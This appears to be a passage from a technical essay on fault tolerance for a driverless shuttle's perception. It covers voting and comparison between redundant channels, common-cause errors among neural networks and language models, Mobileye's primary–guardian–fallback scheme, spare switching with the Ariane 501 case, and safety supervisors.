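| FCOS and SSD, different designs | 67.8% | 25.1% | 7.1% |
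| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, same family | 76.8% | 8.7% | 14.5% |

The pair with different designs had only half as many shared errors, but it disagreed on a quarter of the objects. A shuttle that stopped at every such disagreement would hardly move in traffic. The related pair would stop it less often, partly because its two networks made more of the same mistakes. A low rate of disagreement by itself is therefore not evidence of safety.

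A second camera can also provide diversity, even when both channels run the same network. With one camera and one network, 80.6% of the results were right. Adding an identical network with a camera 30 cm to the side raised the share that at least one channel got right to 84.5%. Adding a different network on the original camera helped more, raising that share to 90.4%.

### What counts as agreement

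Before comparing two object lists, a program has to decide which entries refer to the same object. For boxes in an image, it usually calculates their intersection over union, the area they share divided by the total area they cover:

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Nagao and Machida require an intersection over union of at least 0.5. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways, the shift can be up to a third of their width. That is 10 pixels for a distant pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 100 pixels for a bus 300 pixels wide. The rule therefore allows the fewest pixels of disagreement for small objects, whose positions are often the hardest to determine.

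When several objects are close together, the choice of pairs matters. Qutub and colleagues use an algorithm that considers all possible pairs between the two lists and finds the best overall assignment. Any object left unpaired counts as missing or invented. They can also relax the requirement that the labels match, which makes sense for the shuttle because it has to brake even if one network reports a pedestrian and the other a cyclist in the same place.

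Comparing two estimates of an obstacle's position on the road requires a tolerance in metres. Suppose one detector places an obstacle 30.0 metres ahead and another places it at 30.8 metres, after correction for timing. The difference may be harmless. If each detector's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, 6% of correct pairs will differ by at least 0.8 metres. A tolerance of 0.5 metres would reject 24% of correct pairs, while a tolerance of 1 metre would reject 1.8%.

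But a difference of 0.8 metres can also have other causes:

| Cause of the 0.8 m difference | Tolerance of 0.5 m | Tolerance of 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary measurement error | False alarm | Correct match |
| Two people, each detector has missed one | Detects a problem | Hides both misses |
| One position is in the shuttle's path, the other beside it | Detects a problem | Hides opposite decisions |

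The comparator would treat a parent and child standing 0.8 metres apart as one person. The third case arises when the positions differ sideways. A tolerance of 1 metre straight ahead and 0.3 metres sideways would avoid some of these errors. The shuttle should also use the shorter of the two matched distances. If one detector is right, the shorter distance cannot be too long, but the average could be half a metre too long.

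Designers could compare the channels' braking commands instead of obstacle positions. If both channels command full braking, the 0.8-metre difference in position no longer matters. But comparing commands reveals some missed obstacles late. If only one channel has detected a person 60 metres ahead, neither will brake yet, and their commands will differ only once the shuttle is within braking distance of the person. Comparing the lists of detected obstacles would have revealed the disagreement 2 seconds earlier.

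Planned paths are harder to compare because there may be several good ones. If one planner steers left around a parked van and the other steers right, their paths may be 4 metres apart and both safe, but the average of the two would hit the van. Each channel can check the other's path against its own list of obstacles instead of measuring the distance between the two paths.

### Why a duplex cannot identify the faulty channel

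If the camera channel reports a person and the radar channel reports an empty road, the camera may have detected someone who isn't there or the radar may have missed someone who is. The comparison doesn't show which. Always trusting the better channel doesn't solve this. In the mixed pair of digit classifiers, the convolutional network was right on 135 of the 158 disputed images and the simpler classifier on 17, but always siding with the convolutional network would let through all 42 of its mistakes.

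Airbus avoids having to decide which channel is faulty by disconnecting both and switching to another computer. With only one pair of channels, the shuttle can follow the more cautious one and brake if either detects an obstacle. It then misses an obstacle only if both channels do, but it also brakes for false detections by either. An aircraft may have no cautious option, since pushing the nose down and failing to push it down can both be dangerous. To keep operating on the healthy channel, the system needs a self-test or a third unit that can identify the faulty one.

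### Rules for non-identical outputs

The Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests using separate labelling rules, sensors and training data to make redundant networks differ. It also mentions comparing decisions from different networks to remove false detections. But its clause on redundancy doesn't give a rule for matching outputs or a method for setting a tolerance.

A standard could hardly prescribe a single tolerance, because an error of 1 metre matters less straight ahead than at the edge of the shuttle's path. It could instead require developers to define agreement for each type of output, including how they pair objects, how old the data may be, how they count intermittent disagreements, and what happens to an object that only one channel reports. For each tolerance, they would have to show that the vehicle can survive the largest error it allows, as Airbus does for its aircraft.

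Developers would also need to measure how often the channels disagree when both outputs are acceptable, and how often they agree when both are wrong. The comparator can record every disagreement, but it cannot detect wrong agreements. Without the true labels, the 19 digits that both networks misread in the same way would have counted as successes.

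## Three or more channels and the problem of shared errors

When two of the shuttle's channels disagree, a third allows a majority vote, so the shuttle can get a usable answer even though one channel is wrong. Engineers call this triple modular redundancy. The safety it adds depends largely on how often two channels are wrong about the same thing.

### The majority vote

Suppose each channel misses a pedestrian with probability p, and the channels fail independently. The vote misses the pedestrian if two channels do or if all three do. There are three possible pairs, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three channels miss with probability p³:

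P(vote misses) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 1%, the vote misses about 3 pedestrians in 10,000, compared with 100 for a single channel. Voting helps only while p is below 50%; if each channel misses 60% of pedestrians, the vote misses 65%.

Designers can also set a different threshold. In the table, each channel misses 1% of pedestrians and reports a pedestrian who isn't there in 1% of empty scenes, again independently of the other channels.

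| Channels needed to trigger braking | Pedestrians missed | Empty scenes with braking |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1 in a million | 3% |
| Two of three | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Three of three | 3% | 1 in a million |

Braking on any one report is safest for pedestrians, but it makes the shuttle brake in 3% of empty scenes, which is too often for practical use. The majority rule reduces both missed pedestrians and false braking compared with a single channel.

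### The beta factor

Some causes affect every channel at once. A flood can short-circuit three computers in the same cabinet, for example. The beta-factor model, which engineers use for hardware, assumes that a share β of each channel's failures comes from such common causes and that the rest are independent. For small p, the formula becomes approximately

P(vote misses) ≈ βp + 3((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1% and β = 10%, the shared part contributes 10 failures in 10,000 and the independent part 2.4. The total of about 12 is four times the figure for independent channels.

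| Shared part β | Vote failures per 10,000 if each channel fails 100 times | Vote failures per 10,000 if each channel fails 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 3.9 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 12.4 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 50.7 | 5.0 |

Voting cannot bring the failure rate below βp, so it can reduce a single channel's failure rate by at most a factor of 1/β. If β is 10%, that limit is a factor of ten, no matter how reliable the channels are or how many more the designers add.

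Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026) split the failures of complex channels in much the same way in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, which compares four architectures for driverless cars on motorways. They assume that simple parts, such as the voter, are isolated well enough to fail only independently.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

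The beta factor describes shared failures but doesn't explain why separately written programs would have them. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the results. Its supporters expected separate teams to make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

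Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Their counts also show how much voting would have helped. On average, a single program failed on 702 of the million tests. In a group of three programs, at least two failed on the same test 37 times, averaged over all 2,925 possible groups. If failures had been independent, this would have happened about once. Voting would therefore have reduced failures about 19-fold instead of 640-fold, which corresponds to a β of about 5%. In some of these joint failures the programs may have given different wrong answers, and a voter could then at least have detected that there was no majority.

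Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. Several checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0° and forgot that 180° also means a straight line. Neither mistake came from the specification. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and the programmers named much the same parts when asked what they had found most difficult.

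The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. However, later work supports their conclusion. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, cite several experiments, including a programming competition with thousands of entrants. They conclude that a diverse pair typically fails ten to a hundred times less often than one program, which is a large gain but usually much smaller than if the programs failed independently.

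Cost used to limit N-version programming, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are experimenting with it again because language models now write programs cheaply. If one model writes all three versions, though, the same mistakes may appear in each.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee had already put the idea of difficulty into mathematical form in 1985. Consider all the programs that competent teams might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that would fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

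P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure probability, and its square is the probability that two programs would both fail on an input if their failures were independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams that wrote them had no contact.

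The same applies to networks. Suppose three networks each miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in dry daylight and 1 in 100 in rain at dusk, and 1% of encounters take place in rain at dusk. Even if the networks fail independently within each condition, a majority vote misses about 3 pedestrians in a million, which is 25 times the figure calculated from the average miss rate. Rain at dusk accounts for 99% of those misses.

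Voting increases the error rate on the hardest inputs. If 90% of all networks that developers might train would miss a person behind an umbrella, a majority vote among three networks chosen at random would miss that person 97% of the time.

Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately different methods can do better. If channels A and B have different difficulty functions,

P(both fail) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

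If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the two channels fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The aim of diversity is therefore to give the channels different hard inputs, and using separate teams is not enough to achieve this.

### What networks share

Training gives channels more ways to share difficulty. The most obvious is a shared collection of images, whose gaps end up in every network.

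Shared labels can do similar damage that is harder to notice. Suppose labellers follow a rule to leave a pedestrian unmarked if more than half the body is hidden. Every network trained on these labels learns to ignore such pedestrians. If the test images are labelled by the same rule, the testers will count the misses as correct.

Developers also usually build a vision network by starting with a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large general collection of images, and adjusting it to their task. Two competing companies may start with the same pretrained model. If their networks also receive images from the same camera, a drop of water on the lens can mislead both.

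Retraining can create new shared errors. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a network to recognise attacks in computer traffic and then retrained it with twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it got 784 cases wrong that it had previously got right. These were nearly half of the retrained network's roughly 1,700 errors. If the shuttle's camera network had been compensating for a weakness in the lidar channel, retraining could remove that protection while improving the camera network's overall accuracy. Bloomfield and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

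### Recent measurements of shared errors

Driving-simulator tests by Nagao and Machida show how many errors object detectors share. The table gives estimates of β for three of the detector pairs they tested, assuming that the two detectors in each pair are equally accurate.

| Pair | Neither right | Expected if independent | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD, different designs | 7.1% | 3.9% | 25% |
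| RetinaNet and FCOS, same type of feature extractor | 8.7% | 2.8% | 47% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, same family | 14.5% | 3.6% | 76% |

These estimates should not be applied directly to a shuttle, because the simulator labels every object automatically, perhaps including some that are barely visible, and a loosely drawn box also counts as an error. But even the most diverse of the three pairs has a much higher β than Knight and Leveson's programs.

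Additional models helped less and less. One detector got 19.4% of the results wrong. With three detectors, all were wrong on 6.8%, and with five, all were wrong on 4.4%. If the others were as accurate as the first and failed independently, the last two figures would be 0.7% and 0.03%.

Those percentages are also the best a voter could do, because it may reject a correct answer that only one of the five detectors gives. Nagao and Machida measured the combined output with mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding objects and placing their boxes correctly. A majority vote of three detectors scored 0.560, while the best of the three scored 0.588 alone. Four detectors scored 0.609 when two had to agree, but five scored 0.559 when three had to agree. Adding channels can therefore make the combined detector worse if the voting rule does not suit them.

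Language models show the same pattern when answering legal questions. In the benchmark from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. The majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. This is the worst kind of shared error for a voter, because identical wrong answers can outvote the correct one.

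*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers far more models, including 349 in one dataset and 71 in another. Models often agreed when both were wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one dataset and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. If the same holds for vision networks, β may rise as the channels improve, and the voted system would then lose some of the gain from better channels.

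### Which kinds of diversity have evidence behind them

The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists several ways to make redundant networks differ, including separate labelling rules, sensors, training data, teams, problem formulations and hardware. It does not rank them, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The most direct evidence is for varying the **architecture** between channels. In Nagao and Machida's tests, the best set of three used detectors with different designs, and all three were wrong on just over 5% of the results. Sets dominated by the closely related YOLO models did worse. The gain from different designs was still far smaller than it would have been if the detectors' errors were independent.

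There are strong physical arguments for using different **sensors**, but fewer measurements. Several cameras of the same type help only moderately. Adding four cameras up to 60 cm to the side, all using the same network, reduced the share of results that every channel got wrong from 19.4% to 9.7%. Using a second, different network with the original camera helped just as much.

Sensors that use different physical principles should help more, because low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that radar and lidar can both miss a stationary object, because the algorithms sometimes fail to distinguish it from the background. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes software faults that freeze or delay the data before the system combines it. Using different sensors helps little against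 such faults if all the data pass through the same program.

**Training data** ought to matter a great deal, since the data largely replace the specification. Bloomfield and colleagues cite character recognition studies from the late 1990s which found that careful planning of the training can promote diversity, but which gave little practical advice on how to do it. Two datasets can differ in every image and still have the same gap, for instance if both teams filmed only in dry weather.

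No comparable measurements exist for **labels**, but the argument for separate labelling rules is strong. A shared rule about how to label hidden pedestrians affects every network, just as the 60 cm rule affects every copy of a program.

**Task formulation** means giving the channels different tasks. One channel could look for pedestrians while another looks for free road surface, so the second may catch a person whose unusual outline the first misses. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes a more radical version, in which one network computes steering and braking directly from the image, alongside a conventional chain of separate steps. The paper surveys designs and does not measure how often their channels fail together.

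**Hardware** diversity protects against processor faults but not against the network's learned mistakes.

The evidence on **separate teams** is the most disappointing. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson identified in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

### Voting on a lane

A majority is easy to define when each channel answers yes or no. For a single number, such as a distance, the voter can take the middle of three values, as the Airbus computers in the Qantas case did for most measurements. More complicated outputs, such as a lane or a planned path, have no obvious middle.

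Drago and colleagues describe a voter that accepts an output if at least two of the three channels roughly agree. When all three differ, the voter forwards none of their outputs, and the vehicle carries out a stored stopping manoeuvre. The channels can differ even when all of them are right, because sound planners may choose different paths. The model also includes what they call a bad majority, in which two faulty channels produce the same unsafe command. Another weakness is that when two channels have gone silent, the voter accepts the remaining channel's output with nothing to compare it with.

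When channels only have to agree roughly, one output can match two others that do not match each other. With a tolerance of 1 metre, an obstacle reported at 30.8 metres matches one at 30.0 metres and one at 31.6 metres, but those two do not match. The designers have to decide whether that is a majority of three or two competing majorities of two.

The driver-assistance company Mobileye has proposed a different solution, the primary–guardian–fallback scheme. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* (Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, 2024) illustrates it with lane detection. The primary system predicts where the lane is, and the guardian checks whether that prediction is valid. If it is, the car uses it. Otherwise the car uses the fallback system's prediction, so there is no need to measure how similar two lanes are.

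Mobileye explains that for a yes-or-no decision, the scheme is the same as a majority vote. Suppose the camera is the primary, radar the guardian and lidar the fallback. If camera and radar agree on whether to brake, the car follows them. If they disagree, lidar decides, and because there are only two options, its answer always matches one of theirs.

The arithmetic is the same too. Suppose each system fails independently with probability ε. The scheme gives a wrong result in three cases:

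- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it: ε²
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong: ε²(1 − ε)
- The primary is right, the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong: ε²(1 − ε)

The sum is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same formula as for the majority vote. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state as a theorem that the error is of the order of ε², and they state that this assumes independence. If each system fails once in 1,000 hours, the combined system would fail about once in 330,000 hours. If 10% of the failures are shared, it would fail about once in 10,000 hours.

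The scheme resembles a checker with a fallback, but it has no simple, verified part that keeps the car safe whatever the others do. Its safety therefore depends entirely on the channels being independent of one another. Different sensors help, but the company's training method could undermine that independence. The slides describe one large "teacher" network that trains smaller "student" networks for the whole range of products. If the primary and the guardian were students of the same teacher, they could inherit the same mistakes.

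Mobileye intends the scheme for rare, unpredictable errors, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*. It uses the methods of ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, to deal with errors that it can reproduce on a test track, such as failing to recognise a baby lying on the road. This division is sensible, because an error that recurs in every test is unlikely to occur independently in each system. But rare errors are not necessarily independent either. A person behind an umbrella may be too rare to appear in testing and still be hard for all three systems to detect.

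Mobileye (2026) reported that the certification body TÜV SÜD formally recommended the company's safety management system in March 2026. The recommendation concerns how the company manages safety and cannot replace a measurement of how often the three systems fail together.

### Three wrong networks as a "safe fault"

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, looked for a way to fit redundant networks into ISO 26262, the car safety standard. The standard classes a fault as safe if it does not significantly increase the risk of violating a safety goal. Developers can normally treat combinations of three or more independent hardware faults as safe and need no further measures against them. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that simultaneous wrong outputs from three or more learned components could also count as a safe fault.

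They attach several conditions. The components must work independently, on sufficiently separate elements, and must either use different kinds of input or have different models, training data and development teams. Each component must detect its own faults and stop its output before it can disturb the others. Even then, the developers may need measures against systematic failures at the original ASIL.

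Ignoring triple faults is reasonable for hardware. If a chip fails once in a million hours, the chance that three independent chips all fail during the same 10-hour day is about 10⁻¹⁵. Encountering a pedestrian does not make all three chips wear out at the same moment.

The same pedestrian can cause all three networks to fail, so their failures may not be independent. Suppose each network misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, the shuttle encounters 20 pedestrians in its path per hour, and it brakes if any network detects one. If the networks fail independently, all three miss the same pedestrian 2 × 10⁻¹¹ times per hour, which is far better than SIL 4 requires. If they share 10% of their misses, the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or 20 times the upper limit for SIL 1. To stay below the limit for SIL 3, they would have to share fewer than 1 in 20,000 of their misses.

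Showing this by testing with 95% confidence is barely practical. It would take about 60,000 separate misses by one network without a case in which the other two also missed. At 1 miss per 10,000 pedestrians, that means 600 million pedestrians, or more than eight years of driving for a fleet of 1,000 shuttles. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that for conventional software, too, experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

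The condition that each component detects its own faults is also hard to meet. A network that has missed the person behind the umbrella normally gives no sign of it, and the three checkers in the landing study together caught fewer than half of the wrong outputs.

Morikawa and Matsubara themselves call it an open technical problem whether the error rates of learned components can fall to the level of hardware. They also gave the proposal the worst total score of their five concepts for cost and difficulty, 11 points against 5 to 7 for the others. The proposal is useful mainly because it shows what evidence is missing. Without a measured rate of shared errors, the number three has no special significance, and developers should not treat the combined failure as safe.

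### What a common-cause score would have to ask about training

Part 6 of IEC 61508 explains how to estimate β for hardware. Assessors give points for measures such as physical separation, different technologies and separate design teams. The total determines β, which is at most 10% for a pair of channels. Assessors also give points for training, which here refers to training engineers, not models.

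Three networks on separate computers from separate teams could score well and still share a pretrained model. For learned channels, a scoring scheme would need questions such as these:

- Do the channels share training images, or images from the same places, seasons and weather?
- Did the same people, rules or automatic tools label the data?
- Do the channels start from the same pretrained model, or learn from the same teacher network?
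- Did the developers use the same simulator to generate rare cases?
- Which conditions are hard for each channel, and do they overlap?
- Has anyone retrained a channel since the last joint test?

A supplier may not know whether its channels share training data, particularly if it bought a pretrained model without a record of that data. An assessor should then assume that they do, because not knowing of a common cause of errors doesn't show that there isn't one.

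Points alone would not be enough, since nobody knows how much a separate set of labels reduces β. Developers would also have to run all the channels on the same scenes and report, for each important condition, how often the others fail when one does. The labels for these tests must come from a source that none of the channels used in training. No finite test can show that redundant networks have no common cause failures, although the Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests showing this through simulation. If 3,000 separate misses by one network include none that the others share, the shared fraction could still be 0.1%, and the developers should use that figure instead of zero.

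## Reconfiguring the system after a fault

A voter can outvote a faulty channel, but the channel remains in the system. If one of three channels has failed, a second failure leaves the voter without a working majority. Reconfiguration removes the faulty channel and, where possible, replaces it with a spare. According to Johnson (2022) in *An Introduction to the Design and Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, three voting channels and one spare can tolerate two faults if the spare replaces the first faulty channel before the second fault occurs, while voting alone would need five channels.

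### From detection to recovery

Suppose the shuttle runs its camera network on one computer and has a second computer as a spare. When the first computer develops a fault, the system has to go through these steps:

1. Detect that something is wrong, for example by a comparison or a self-test.
2. Locate the fault. A missing obstacle could be due to the camera, the cable or the computer, and a new computer does not repair a camera.
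3. Isolate the faulty computer, so that the brakes no longer accept its commands.
4. Start the spare and connect it to the camera.
5. Restore its state, meaning what it needs to know from earlier images. One image shows where a pedestrian is, but not how fast the pedestrian is walking.
6. Confirm that the spare's output is plausible.
7. Return to normal later, when the first computer works again.

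If the first step fails, the others never begin, however many spares there are. Some designs avoid the second step. Johnson describes channels that work in permanent pairs. When the two channels in a pair disagree, the system discards both and switches to another pair, without having to find out which was wrong. Airbus does much the same with its duplex flight-control computers. However, each fault also takes a healthy channel out of service.

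Until the spare takes over, the system may produce a wrong output or none. According to Johnson, designers therefore rely on spares alone mainly where brief interruptions are acceptable, as on many satellites, and use voting, with or without spares, for critical computations. The shuttle falls between these two cases because it can brake during the interruption.

### Hot, warm and cold spares

A hot spare runs continuously in step with the main channel. A cold spare is switched off until the system needs it. A warm spare is partly ready, for example with its program in memory but not running. *On-Demand Triple Modular Redundancy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stoffel, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reports takeover times from its own tests and from earlier studies. The last column converts these times to distances for the shuttle.

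| Arrangement | Time to take over | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Hot: second copy already running | at most 0.04 s | 0.6 m |
| Warm: program loaded but paused | at most 3.2 s | 48 m |
| Restart of a program together with its software environment | at least 16.8 s | 252 m |

The times come from different programs and computers, so only their rough sizes can be compared. The shuttle needs 22.5 metres to stop, so with anything slower than a hot spare it has to start braking before the spare is ready.

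A hot spare uses as much power as the main channel and wears out at the same rate. A cold spare saves power and usually lasts longer, but it requires regular tests because a fault could otherwise go unnoticed until the system needs the spare.

Several functions can share a spare. *Evaluation Methodologies of Dynamically Reconfigurable Systems in the Automotive Industry* (Bertelo, 2019) describes the AutoKonf project, in which braking and steering each have their own control unit and a third unit allows the system to reconfigure them. If one spare can replace either unit, sharing it reduces the number of units from four to three but leaves no spare for a second fault.

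### Degraded modes

If the shuttle has no equivalent spare for a failed component, it can keep operating with reduced capability. Suppose the camera fails, and the radar can reliably detect a pedestrian only within 10 metres. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the shuttle can then safely travel at up to 8.6 m/s. It could also restrict itself to a smaller operating domain, such as the part of the route where it has its own lane, or drive to the next stop and end the trip there.

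The change to the new mode can be more dangerous than the mode itself. The shuttle is travelling at 15 m/s when the camera fails, and slowing to 8.6 m/s takes 1.3 seconds and 15 metres. Until then, it is moving too fast to rely on its radar alone. It could use the camera's last list of obstacles, but that list won't include a child who steps off the kerb after the camera fails. If the designers cannot accept this risk, they have to lower the normal speed or provide a better second sensor.

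In *Assured Reconfiguration*, Knight and Strunk (2005) argue that designers should plan from the start for the system to run with fewer functions. Hardware now fails much less often, while developers mostly cannot assure complex software. They therefore see no need to guarantee every function to an extreme level, as long as the system can occasionally run with fewer functions and remain safe. On the shuttle, this would mean putting most of the assurance effort into the radar mode and the switch to it.

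### The chance that the switch works

Let q be the probability that a channel fails during a trip, and c the probability that the switch to the spare works when the main channel has failed. The trip succeeds if the main channel lasts, or if it fails, the switch works and the spare lasts:

success = (1 − q) + q·c·(1 − q)

Engineers call c the coverage. Unlike diagnostic coverage, it includes every step from detection to confirmation. If the system detects 95% of faults, correctly locates 98% of those it detects, and starts the spare in time for 97% of those it correctly locates, c is about 90%. The table shows the effect of c when q is 1%.

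| Arrangement | Failed trips per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| No spare | 100 |
| One spare, c = 90% | 10.9 |
| Two spares, c = 90% for each switch | 10.1 |
| One spare, c = 99% | 2.0 |
| One spare, c = 100% | 1.0 |

A second spare hardly helps when the switch is unreliable, because most of the failed trips are then due to the switch.

The formula assumes that the channels fail independently, so the main channel's failure does not change the spare's chance of lasting. This is reasonable for chips that fail from wear. If the channels can share a cause of failure, the last factor becomes 1 − r, where r is the probability that the spare fails given that the main channel has failed. With r at 50%, about 50 trips in 10,000 fail even if the switch is perfect. For two copies of one network processing the same scene, r is practically 1, and the spare does not protect against the network's own mistakes.

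### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about half a minute after lift-off. It had two inertial reference units, with identical hardware and software, to measure its movement and orientation. One was a hot spare for the other. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, explains why the spare did not help.

The units' software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine, which aligned the unit before launch, kept running for about 40 seconds of the flight, although it no longer had any purpose. It converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value went over this limit. The spare unit shut down first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer could not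 switch to the spare, and it processed the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data. It then swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that did not exist, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

The hardware in both units was working. Their specification required them to stop the processor after any software exception, an error that interrupts the normal program. The board attributed this to a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures", for which shutting down and using the spare is a sensible response. Restarting a unit was not feasible because it could not easily recalculate the rocket's orientation in flight. A cold spare would have had the same problem.

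Two copies of the shuttle's network are as vulnerable to a shared mistake as the Ariane units were, and the mistake is harder to detect. The Ariane units reported a failure, but a network that misses the person behind the umbrella outputs an ordinary list of obstacles, so nothing triggers a switch to the spare copy. If a checker does reject the image, the spare copy produces the same list, and the checker rejects that too.

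The Ariane board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimates. For the shuttle, this is good advice only if the estimate comes with a warning that it may be wrong. Otherwise the braking program could treat an empty list of detected objects as a sign that the road is clear, much as Ariane's main computer treated diagnostic data as flight data.

### A third computer that reruns the task

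Stoffel's design handles the hardware faults for which identical spares are suitable. Two vehicle computers run the same program on the same input. Each computes a short checksum of its result, and they compare checksums before passing the result on.

A third computer holds the program in memory without running it. If the checksums from the other two computers differ, the third fetches the stored input and repeats the calculation. The system treats whichever computer disagrees with the third as faulty, shuts down the program on it, and lets the third take its place while the program restarts. The original computer then takes over again, and the third returns to standby.

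The third computer can hold many paused programs, so the whole vehicle needs only one such computer. If the driving software needs ten computers, this design uses 21, while keeping three copies of everything would take 30.

Stoffel tested the design on a bench and in a heavy truck, with a neural network that detects lanes, and simulated a hardware fault by changing one checksum. The system identified the faulty computer and continued, but in the worst case this took 3.2 seconds, during which a truck at 80 km/h travels 71 metres. Stoffel therefore suggests braking gently, at 3 m/s², while the system reconfigures. By Stoffel's calculation, a truck that did this 50 metres behind a car making an emergency stop would come to rest 4.6 metres short of the car. During the reconfiguration, a small safety processor could steer the truck along the last path known to be valid.

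The shuttle can stop from 15 m/s in 3 seconds, before the third computer would be ready. If it brakes firmly whenever the checksums differ, the third computer's main benefit is that passengers can continue their trip afterwards.

Each test ran only once, with 1,000 inputs, so the true worst case may be longer. While the third computer is in use, the system cannot tolerate another fault. The design works only for programs that treat each input separately, so it cannot be used for a program that tracks pedestrians from image to image. Stoffel proposes copying such a program's state to the third computer after every step, or replaying earlier inputs, but did not test either.

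The three computers run identical copies of the network, so they share its learned mistakes. Using different networks would not solve this, because their outputs would differ slightly on almost every image and their checksums would almost never match.

### A safety supervisor for automated driving

*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposes a spare channel, the supervisor, that is deliberately different from the main, or nominal, channel. The nominal channel does the normal driving and may include learned components. The supervisor has its own sensors and simpler, more predictable algorithms. It can only perform safety manoeuvres. These include pulling over, because stopping at once may be dangerous in a tunnel or the fast lane of a motorway.

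One part of the supervisor monitors the nominal channel and decides whether to switch. Another part is a hot spare for a degraded mode and continuously plans a safety manoeuvre so that the manoeuvre can start immediately.

The supervisor checks internal and external conditions. Internal conditions concern the nominal channel, such as its error reports or a difference between its planned path and the vehicle's actual path. External conditions concern the traffic, such as the estimated risk of a collision within the next few seconds. A high risk alone does not justify a switch, since another driver may have caused it. If a car cuts in front of the shuttle and the nominal channel brakes, the supervisor should not interfere, but it takes over if the nominal channel fails to respond.

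The nominal channel also monitors the supervisor, which sends a regular signal to show that it is working. If the signal stops, the nominal channel has to bring the vehicle to a safe state, because nothing now protects against the nominal channel's own faults.

In the design by Törngren and colleagues, the supervisor handles hardware faults and systematic faults in the nominal channel. They leave open whether it can also handle what they call performance limitations, such as failing to detect an object in difficult light. A simpler and more cautious detector might catch some of these cases, but it could also create new hazards by making the vehicle brake for objects that aren't there. This open question is the most important gap for the shuttle, because its failure to detect the person behind the umbrella is a performance limitation. Törngren and colleagues present no experiments, and they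 leave the question of how to return control to the nominal channel for later work.

### When the trouble lies in the scene

Reconfiguration works best when there is a broken part to find. Suppose low sun between two buildings makes a shuttle's neural network lose a pedestrian for 1.5 seconds. A checker detects the error, but the camera, the computer and the weights have not changed since the shuttle left the depot. There is therefore nothing to replace, and restarting the network only reloads the same weights. Two seconds later the shuttle is in the shade and the network works again.

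Törngren and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 treats faults as independent of the driving situation, whereas performance limitations appear only in particular situations. A worn chip can therefore be replaced with any healthy chip of the same type, but the spare for a camera network in low sun has to be something that works in those conditions, such as radar.

It also makes it hard to decide how long the system should use the spare. If the system isolates the camera channel for the rest of the trip, it loses a healthy channel, as Ariane lost two healthy units. If it returns to the camera as soon as the alarm ends, it may have to switch again at the next gap between buildings.

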